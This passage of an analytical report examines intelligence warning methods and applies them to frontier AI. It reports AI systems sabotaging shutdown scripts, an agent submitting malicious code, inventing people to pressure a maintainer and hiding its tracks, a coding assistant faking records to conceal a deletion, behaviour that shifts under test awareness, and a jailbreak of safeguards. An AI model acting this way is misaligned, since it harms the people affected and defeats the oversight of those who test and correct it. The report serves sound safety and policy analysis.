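| European Union, Crimea, 2014 | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |
| United States, Ukraine, 2022 | Near success | Full success | Full success |
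| Israel, October 2023 | Significant failure | Significant failure | Unclear |

The election case shows why separate grades help. American agencies knew in 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic National Committee's computers. An FBI agent telephoned the committee to warn it, but the switchboard transferred him to a general help desk. The committee did not fully cooperate until June 2016. More spying on Russia would not have fixed these problems, because the agencies already knew about the intrusion.

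Ikani treats the American warning about Ukraine as an unqualified success. "Near success" seems a fairer grade for the analysis, because the agencies badly misjudged how the war would go. Israel's political grade is unclear because the prime minister may never have received the warning, and the scale has no grade for a leader who was never warned.

Grades also depend on whose warning system is reviewed. Ukraine's leaders had much of the same warning as Biden but would get a lower political grade. *Heed the warning* (Ikani, 2026), a later study for NATO's college in Rome, examined Ukraine, the fall of Kabul in 2021 and the 2023 coup in Niger. In all three, the main shortfall was that NATO's members did not turn their different national views into a working consensus.

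The typology is good for finding which step failed in a particular case, but it can't show how often warning works. The three cases Ikani graded in 2025 were all events that happened, so none could be a false alarm. For Poland in December 1980, the analytical grade depends on how real the threat of invasion was, which historians disagree about.

### Did the indications analysts have a good record?

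Grabo thought that the indications method had a good record but that people seldom believed its warnings. Her examples include the two forecasts about Korea in 1950. She was in a position to know about warnings that never reached the history books, but she was also defending her own profession.

Two correct forecasts are weak evidence for a method unless we also know how many false alarms it produced. By Davis's account, there had been repeated warnings before North Korea attacked, so at least one of Grabo's successes may have followed several false alarms. Her claim that leaders seldom believed the analysts also weakens her case for the method. If leaders seldom believed the warnings, they seldom acted to prevent the events. The method's record would then look better than that of an equally good method that leaders trusted, because some of the events that method predicted would have been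 prevented.

To support the claim, researchers would need every judgment the indications analysts made over some period, including their judgments that nothing was about to happen. Each judgment would need a date, a defined event and an estimate of how likely the event was. Researchers would also need ordinary analysts' judgments on the same questions, and someone to judge the outcomes without knowing who had made each forecast.

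Some of this material should exist, since a Watch Committee that reported every week from late 1950 to 1974 would have produced about 1,200 reports. But those reports contain conclusions that all the agencies had accepted, while Grabo's claim is largely about a minority whom colleagues overruled. Researchers would also have to find the minority's drafts and memoranda. Until somebody does this, her claim is plausible but unproven.

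### The forecasts that someone did count

Canada has much better data for ordinary intelligence forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts' internal drafts gave each forecast a probability on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10, although the finished reports left the numbers out. Two outside experts determined what had happened.

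The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, which is the average of:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect score is 0. Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074.

They were also well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as forecast. The typical gap between forecast probability and actual frequency was about 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were underconfident. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes shrank the gap to about 4 points by raising the odds in every forecast to the power of 2.2. This turns a forecast of 75 per cent (odds of 3 to 1) into one of 92 per cent (about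 11 to 1). They advised other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying this correction.

The sample left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because they were too vague, or their outcomes too mixed, for the experts to say clearly whether they had come true. It also left out the 16 per cent of the original forecasts that had no number because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might". Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50 per cent raised the Brier score to 0.097, which is still good.

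Mandel and Barnes drew on 3,622 forecasts for their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, and could code 2,013 of them. They translated words such as "likely" into numbers and again found that the forecasts were good but underconfident. They found no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

American evidence is less clear. A 2018 study compared intelligence reports with a market in which US intelligence staff bet on events. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so readers had to estimate the probabilities they implied. According to *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, those estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions, so the comparison may have measured the readers' accuracy more than that of the reports.

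### Why these scores say little about surprise attacks

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the Canadian results but doubted how far they applied elsewhere. About 96 per cent of the forecasts were for less than a year ahead, and over half received nearly perfect scores, which suggests that many questions were easy. The experts had also rated the questions' difficulty afterwards, when an event that didn't happen may seem to have been unlikely all along.

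Their most important objection for warning is that the Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. They point out that analysts should not expect public praise if their only error was to miss World War III.

Suppose two analysts each assess the same 1,000 situations, one of which leads to an attack. The first gives every situation a 1 per cent chance of attack. The second gives 990 of them a 1 per cent chance and the other ten, including the one that leads to the attack, a 30 per cent chance. The second analyst has exaggerated the danger in those ten cases and gets a worse Brier score, 0.0014 against 0.0011.

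But her forecasts are far more useful. In the earlier example, State B loses 100 units in an invasion if its army stays at home and 40 if it has mobilised, and mobilising costs 3. The first analyst's forecast of 1 per cent is never high enough to justify mobilising, so State B loses 100. The second analyst's forecasts lead it to mobilise ten times, which costs 30, and it loses another 40 in the attack, for a total of 70.

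Forecasts of rare events also take a very long time to score. If an agency gives a 5 per cent chance of war each year, and each year is independent, it would take about 60 years without war to provide strong evidence that 5 per cent was too high (0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05). Good results on routine questions are a reason to trust an agency's general competence, but they don't test its forecasts of rare events.

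### What machines now add

In April 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute published *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*. In it, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) found no system that could reliably predict where and when a crisis would break out. They thought AI would be most useful for tracking indicators of conflict across more data and for working out what might follow just after a shock.

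Some of the systems they reviewed scored a country's risk of instability years ahead, some forecast the outcome of expected events such as elections months ahead, and some predicted where events would occur within days or weeks. The long-range scores could be accurate without being useful, because few policymakers need a model to know that Denmark will probably be more stable than Niger.

Balakrishnan and colleagues identified two main obstacles. Wars and coups are rare, and nobody has recorded their causes consistently, so there is little data to train a model on. Individuals also make impulsive choices that no dataset contains, such as the Tunisian fruit seller's self-immolation, which set off the Arab Spring. They proposed a three-phase programme that would first collect better data, then give analysts a set of separate models to compare, and finally build a single simulation of how conflicts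 start.

AI forecasting has improved greatly since then. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. It scores the bots on each yes-or-no question with:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability)

The bots averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did, such as 49 per cent instead of 60. By early 2026, *FutureEval spring results* put them at −1.25 over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put them at −0.26, a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Averaging the bots' forecasts also had limits, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.

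Other contests had similar results. In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is also open to people. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), thought they were close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that the performance of several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

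That second result is weaker, because the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this objection, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer. On some questions, forecasters could also see a betting market's price. According to *The copier line*, a critique of those scores, none of 527 forecasters demonstrably beat the price they saw. A government wondering about a secret invasion plan may have no such price to copy. The Metaculus contests, however, used live human opponents whose forecasts the bots could not see.

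The 2025 assessment is therefore out of date on how well AI forecasts ordinary events, but less so on surprise attacks. Typical Metaculus questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver or whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. Somebody had already thought of these questions and defined what would count as an answer. Israel's analysts in 1973 needed to ask whether Egypt might fight without long-range bombers, and even a good forecaster can't help if nobody asks that question.

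Another problem for warning is that Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions, but it favours the assumption that led many governments to dismiss a warning.

Machines could still help agencies keep better records. A bot can estimate the chance of an attack across hundreds of borders every day and save every answer, including the thousands of times it correctly forecasts no attack. Agencies would have to collect these forecasts as events unfold, because a model asked to "predict" a past event such as the invasion of Czechoslovakia may have been trained on accounts of it. It would then have the same unfair advantage of hindsight as the CIA analysts who replayed the Cuban missile crisis in 1967.

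## Do the methods work for tracking AI developments?

Governments that use AI to forecast wars may also want early warning about AI itself. They would mostly watch frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The two kinds of development that seem most worth warning about are a sudden jump in what the models can do and loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain or correct an AI system that acts outside its authorised limits.

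Neither is much like an invasion:

| | Preparing an invasion | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One government | Several companies in different countries, and the models themselves |
| The decision | Leaders decide to attack | Often nobody decides, because a behaviour can appear that nobody planned |
| The steps | Troops, supplies, orders | Chips and electricity for training, then no agreed sequence |
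| Precedent | Many wars | Many new models, but no large-scale loss of control |
| Who holds the evidence | The adversary, though much of it is outdoors | Private companies, mostly on their own computers |
| The end point | An attack on a particular day | Possibly a gradual change with no date |

The most important difference between warning of war and tracking AI may be that some AI developments happen without anyone deciding on them. Patton's and Grabo's lists mostly trace what happens after leaders choose to prepare for war. A company chooses to train a larger model, but the model may deceive its testers without anyone having chosen that.

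The lack of precedent also makes an indicator list harder to write. For loss of control, analysts can draw on logic and laboratory experiments but, unlike Grabo, have no past case in which the event they fear happened.

Private companies hold the evidence, which is partly an advantage. A government can ask a company in its own country what its models do, or pass a law that requires an answer, whereas it cannot expect a rival state to share its war plan. Foreign companies are much harder to question or compel. Bick and Potter warn that small shifts in money, talent or supplies can produce breakthroughs that intelligence services focused on governments will not see.

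### Data centres as logistics

Computer hardware is the closest match to military supplies. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. A company without access to a large cluster of these chips is therefore unlikely to be training a frontier model by current methods, much as an army without ammunition is unlikely to attack soon.

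Finding the chips does not reveal what they are for, because the same data centre can train a dangerous new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. As an indicator, a data centre therefore has the same weakness as tanks at the border. Smuggled chips may leave no records, and governments may refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military sites. Once a company has trained a model, only a few chips are needed to run it.

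The hardware needed for a given result also falls quickly. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a model takes 100,000 chips today, training an equally capable one over the same length of time two years from now would take about 11,000 chips at the slow rate and 28 at the fast one. Analysts looking for clusters of 50,000 chips would miss it at either rate. Military indicator lists went out of date too, but the number of lorries needed for an invasion never fell this sharply.

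### The surprise of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. The Washington Times (2025) reported that such a competitive and apparently cheap model surprised OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told the newspaper that intelligence agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets well enough.

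DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published a paper on the large model underneath it in December, whereas India had hidden its nuclear tests. People who were surprised by R1 had mostly misjudged the strength of a competitor they could already see. In the chain from evidence to response, this looks like a failure to understand the evidence, although neither Ellis nor Bick and Potter say what the agencies had predicted.

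Counting chips could have made the mistake worse, since American companies had far more of them. A more useful indicator would have been "a Chinese company publishes a method that brings it close to the best American models", with someone assigned to test each claim. Bick and Potter describe a related error, in which many analysts dismissed China's earlier calls for self-reliance in chips and AI because they assumed that China would not accept the costs. American analysts had made a similar assumption about India and sanctions in 1998.

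### Seven indicators of loss of control

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, applied indications and warning to AI directly. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, and drew on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts. They propose seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** the model pursues a goal its operators don't want while appearing to comply.
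- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** it creates false beliefs by lying or leaving things out.
- **Self-preservation:** it avoids shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, permissions or outside help that nobody allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.
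- **Drift:** it gradually loses its safe behaviour after release.

They also define a normal state, Level 0, and five warning levels above it. In shortened form:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 1, low | Researchers see indications only in experiments or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Similar incidents occur across different uses, or two or more indicators appear in one system |
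| 4, severe | Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, the model conceals its actions strategically, and measurable harm occurs |
| 5, emergency | Controls and corrections fail, and harm occurs at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish indicators from indications, and their list gives officials and engineers a shared vocabulary. But the list does less well on the tests that warning analysts apply to their own lists.

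Definitions of loss of control vary. IST defines it as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. A Senate bill of September 2025, which IST also cites, includes cases in which a system merely behaves contrary to instructions. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, reviewed existing definitions and found that some implicitly covered failures that already happen. It proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Without a distinction of this kind, two analysts could agree on every fact and still disagree on whether loss of control had occurred.

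The seven indicators are also not necessary steps toward loss of control, so their absence is only mildly reassuring. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's idea of "passive" loss of control, in which people stop overseeing a system in any meaningful way. That could happen without any of the seven. Most of them are better described as symptoms, since they reveal a tendency that would be dangerous if people couldn't stop the model. Resource acquisition comes closest to a military preparation, because an escaped system needs computers to run on. But a system with wide access to its owner's computers might not need to acquire anything.

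Most of the signs would also appear if control were secure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in one analysis of cyber tests that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable. A company with excellent controls might report more deception than a careless one because it would look harder for it.

Some of IST's evidence is weaker still. One of its examples of goal misgeneralisation is a study that found security flaws in about 12 per cent of 7,700 AI-generated files, but IST gives no rate for human programmers, who also write insecure code. For drift, it relies partly on a 2023 study that compared versions of ChatGPT OpenAI had released months apart, which is poor evidence that ordinary use gradually makes a model less safe.

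According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, all seven indicators have already appeared. They don't label any of their 11 cases as resource acquisition, though the case in which GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA would fit. If they are right, a list that records only whether each behaviour has ever occurred can't provide any further warning. But the appearance of all seven doesn't show that loss of control is near. East German intelligence could cover most of the indicators on RYaN's list without learning whether an attack was coming.

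Rates and severity can still change an estimate. In one experiment IST describes, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. If researchers repeated the same trials with each new model, analysts would learn more from a fall to 5 or a rise to 100 than from the original tick.

The list also needs indicators that could lower the estimate, as State B's border list had. Two could be "monitors catch nearly all the sabotage that testers plant" and "the model accepts shutdown in hundreds of trials that it treats as real". Both test control itself, which the seven indicators mostly leave out.

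### Grading the July 2026 incident

An incident during a British safety test soon provided a trial of IST's levels. On 28 July 2026, security staff at UK AISI noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had been trying to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Staff had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

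In the most serious case, Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity and found no resulting harm.

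Depending on how one reads the criteria, this case could belong at four different levels:

| Level | Argument for it |
|---|---|
| 1 | It happened in a test with unusual settings |
| 2 | It affected real people outside the test, and other recent incidents also involved unauthorised access |
| 3 | At least two indicators appeared in one system |
| 4 | Three indicators appeared in one case, and the model tried to cover its tracks |

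The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) graded the British case Level 2, together with two in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Yet the article finds resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in the British case alone, which is enough for Level 4 if any one criterion suffices.

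The same problem affects an older case from IST's February report. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database and created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion. IST found three indicators in that case too, so on the literal reading, the world had reached Level 4 before IST published its levels.

Level 2 seems a sensible overall judgment of the British case, because people could still stop the model. But analysts had to make that judgment themselves, since the criteria for Levels 1 to 4 don't directly cover whether control held. Separate grades for the behaviour, the setting and the success of the controls would show the reasoning, as Ikani's separate grades do for past warnings. They would also make it easier to compare the British case with one that happened outside testing, in which an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code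 (Anthropic, 2026).

Counting individual actions can also mislead. UK AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, but most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The number of runs with such actions is more informative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. Even the runs were not fully independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

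These rates also depend heavily on the test conditions. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that only six had reached outside organisations' systems, though presumably few of the others had an open internet connection. In some of the British runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the challenge appear to the agent to have no permitted solution.

None of the seven indicators concerns the people in charge. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes but shared one failure: nobody was monitoring the tests. "Agents run with internet access and no live monitoring" would be a good entry for a loss-of-control list because it is observable and operators can correct it before anything goes wrong.

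### When the model knows it is a test

UK AISI could not at first tell whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, and in separate trials they asked it about the maintainer.

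Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions, but in only 3 of 25 samples when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, so a mistaken belief that the maintainer was fictional cannot fully explain the attacks. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

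Mythos 5 also reasoned badly about the evidence. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI. But a human who used such an assistant would have the same file, so the file had a likelihood ratio of about 1. The clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic found a similar bias in its own incidents, in which its models tended to disregard signs that they were on the real internet.

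A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it more often considered that it might be in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree over whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

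This awareness affects the analyst in much the same way as concealment. Suppose an unsafe model attacks in 40 per cent of the tests it takes to be real but only 2 per cent of those it recognises as tests, while a safe model attacks in 1 per cent of either. One test without an attack multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.61 if the model took the test to be real, but by 0.99 if it recognised the test. In the second case, the result is almost no evidence that the model is safe. American analysts had the same problem with satellite pictures that showed no unusual activity at India's test site.

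But deception requires an intent to mislead, and a model might behave well in tests only because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. Its suspicion that it is being tested may also be correct, as it was in these simulations.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 used the idea that the maintainer was part of an exercise as an excuse to attack, whereas models that suspected their own conduct was being tested tended to hold back. Because the effect can go either way, no single correction will work for every test.

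AI researchers have one large advantage over military analysts. They can replay the same moment many times and change one fact, which nobody could do with the weeks before Egypt attacked Israel in 1973. Researchers can often read a model's written reasoning too, though experiments that IST cites found that this reasoning doesn't always include what influenced the model.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes the situation as a simulation. This advice is sound because Mythos 5 produced the same excuse when its targets were real.

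### Is AI research now largely automated?

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the acceleration of AI research by AI as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. If models can do the work that improves models, progress could speed up and leave people less time to notice problems. Analysts could compare two hypotheses. The first is that AI research is now largely automated, with AI choosing, running and interpreting most experiments. The second is that AI assists, but progress still depends mainly on how fast researchers can choose experiments and check the results.

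Anthropic said in a securities filing that its Claude models wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

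The share of code is the more striking number, but it is weaker evidence because one person can write nearly all of a text while another decides what it should say. Language models did most of the drafting of the RAND report, for example, while researchers directed, checked and revised it. The share of research that Claude leads is more relevant, but Anthropic based that estimate on ratings by its own models.

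METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published two further findings in November 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon of 27 hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours.

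An analyst might judge this evidence as follows. The probabilities are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if research is largely automated | Chance if people set the pace | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes over 90% of the code | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| AI leads 26% of the research | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Models improve twice as fast, mostly because of AI | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Time horizons reach 27 hours and keep doubling | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

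Suppose the analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that research is largely automated. The first, third and fourth rows together would raise this to 40 per cent, and adding the second would lower it to 14 per cent. Even the 40 per cent is too high, because the calculation treats those three measures as independent when better models push up all of them at once.

Time horizons measure what models can do, which is different from what a company lets them do. A doubled pace does not require automation either. If AI did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and helped people do the rest one and a half times as fast, research would already take about half as long. Anthropic also said in its filing that each engineer now contributes over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Since its models are improving only about twice as fast, writing code is probably no longer what limits progress. The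 limit could be human judgment, or it could be computing power, which would also hold back a fully automated laboratory.

Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, so the announcement adds little evidence that research is already automated. The trend still deserves attention. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research. Leading a project under supervision is not quite the same as substantially automating research, but a share that rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months could pass 50 per cent between annual reviews.

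Better evidence would show how well the systems do research with less human involvement. A company could measure how many useful new experiments its systems start and finish during a fortnight when most of its researchers are on holiday. It would have to exclude long training runs that people had started beforehand. Suppose an analyst thinks the number has a 0.8 probability of barely falling if the research is automated, and 0.1 if it isn't. If the number then barely fell, the analyst's odds that the research is automated would rise eightfold. The company could also record how often researchers overrule the model's choice of experiment, and whether the results are worse when they don't.

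Only the companies can collect such figures, and Sarma and colleagues think outsiders' estimates from indirect signs will be far less reliable. METR did see internal data and judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

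## Who should run a warning function for frontier AI, and how?

In late 2026, no US agency was publicly known to have the whole job of warning about frontier AI. Several agencies each had part of it, as with intelligence on Soviet forces in 1948. President Trump had assigned many of those parts in June, after Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too good at hacking to release publicly.

### What existed by late 2026

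On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

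Three days later, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) directed the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, and the NSA and others to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The public text creates no warning body or indicator list. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so there may be arrangements that outsiders cannot see.

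The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, does most of the hands-on testing that outsiders know about. Companies give it access under voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations before release, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Yet the June order gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations, not the NSA, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

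That month, agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint public warning that they expected advanced hacking abilities to become widely available within the year. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*. They cited no secret evidence and mostly advised organisations to patch old systems and tighten access. They gave a strategic warning with a rough date, but they addressed it to organisations in general, and no particular official had to make a decision.

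Officials finished the voluntary scheme by the August deadline but did not publish it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The threshold for covered models is classified. The scheme was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The next day, Johnson reported that Senators Cantwell and Rounds wanted mandatory standards and independent testing (*Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026).

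### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

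Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Using it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The company could not check nationality quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

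Anthropic later argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that there had been little to worry about, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and all eight that it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but CyberScoop also reported that older Claude models and open-source Chinese ones already had these abilities. If so, Amazon's report had a likelihood ratio close to 1 on the key question of whether Fable 5 gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

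On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it withdrew the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

Nobody outside the government knew what would end the restrictions. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the department what criteria it would use and who would decide. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export controls against access to a model unprecedented. The department had in effect imposed a licence requirement ten days after Trump signed an order that did not authorise one.

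In this case, officials acted within three days of the release, on evidence that looks weak, whereas most famous warning failures involve leaders who did too little. Of the six links between evidence and response, understanding what the evidence meant seems to be the one that failed. If the officials were wrong, their mistake did harm, because defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

### Five proposals

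The forerunner of the current proposals is a 2024 plan from the Federation of American Scientists. Anyone who discovered a dangerous ability in a model would report it to a government clearinghouse, which would pass it to the people able to defend against it. Later proposals differ mainly in who would run the system and what they could do with a warning:

| Proposal | Host | Inputs | Output | Recipient | Power to act |
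|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator framework | ODNI, with CAISI | Intelligence, company reports, outside tests | Indicators with response triggers | Defending agencies and industry | Responses agreed in advance |
| Threat fusion centre | Not yet chosen | Classified threat reports, company findings | Joint risk assessments and crisis warnings | Security agencies and companies | None of its own |
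| Weekly council | The federal government, with no new agency | Incidents, near misses, new abilities | Weekly classified assessment | One senior White House official | The official can order tests or an emergency response |
| Enlarged CAISI | Commerce Department | Its own tests on secure computers | Emergency assessments and warnings | The President and National Security Council | Can convene senior officials |
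| Bank-style system | Commerce Department | Company reports and three risk scores | Alerts and required safeguards | Expert working groups | Scores tighten the safeguards |

The indicator framework is the closest to traditional I&W. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that ODNI choose measurable signs that AI is approaching a dangerous level of ability. Officials would agree on responses in advance, such as stronger export controls or more spending on automated cyber defence. The memo gives no indicators or thresholds, and choosing them is the hard part. It discusses the framework under the heading of rival states' AI, so it isn't clear how closely ODNI would watch American companies.

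Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, is more concerned with what companies and the government don't tell each other. Companies see suspicious requests to their models, and intelligence agencies know which groups want biological weapons. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes a centre where they would combine what they know in secure facilities, starting with biological threats. Few company employees could see the most sensitive material, because clearances are slow and limited to US citizens, so the centre would also write less secret versions of it.

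Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposed a faster process in an article the Oman Observer published as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Technical leaders from AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials every week to identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent events. Their written assessment would include the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in their knowledge and steps to reduce the risk. This resembles the Watch Committee's weekly cycle, except that the companies would take part and one official would have to decide what to do next.

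The plan for a larger CAISI predates all this. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes making CAISI's director the President's principal adviser on AI risk, with the right to put threat assessments into the President's daily intelligence brief. CAISI had about $10 million a year in mid-2025. The plan would give it $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. The White House would also study whether CAISI needs powers to demand documents or access to models.

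### Mehta's risk scores

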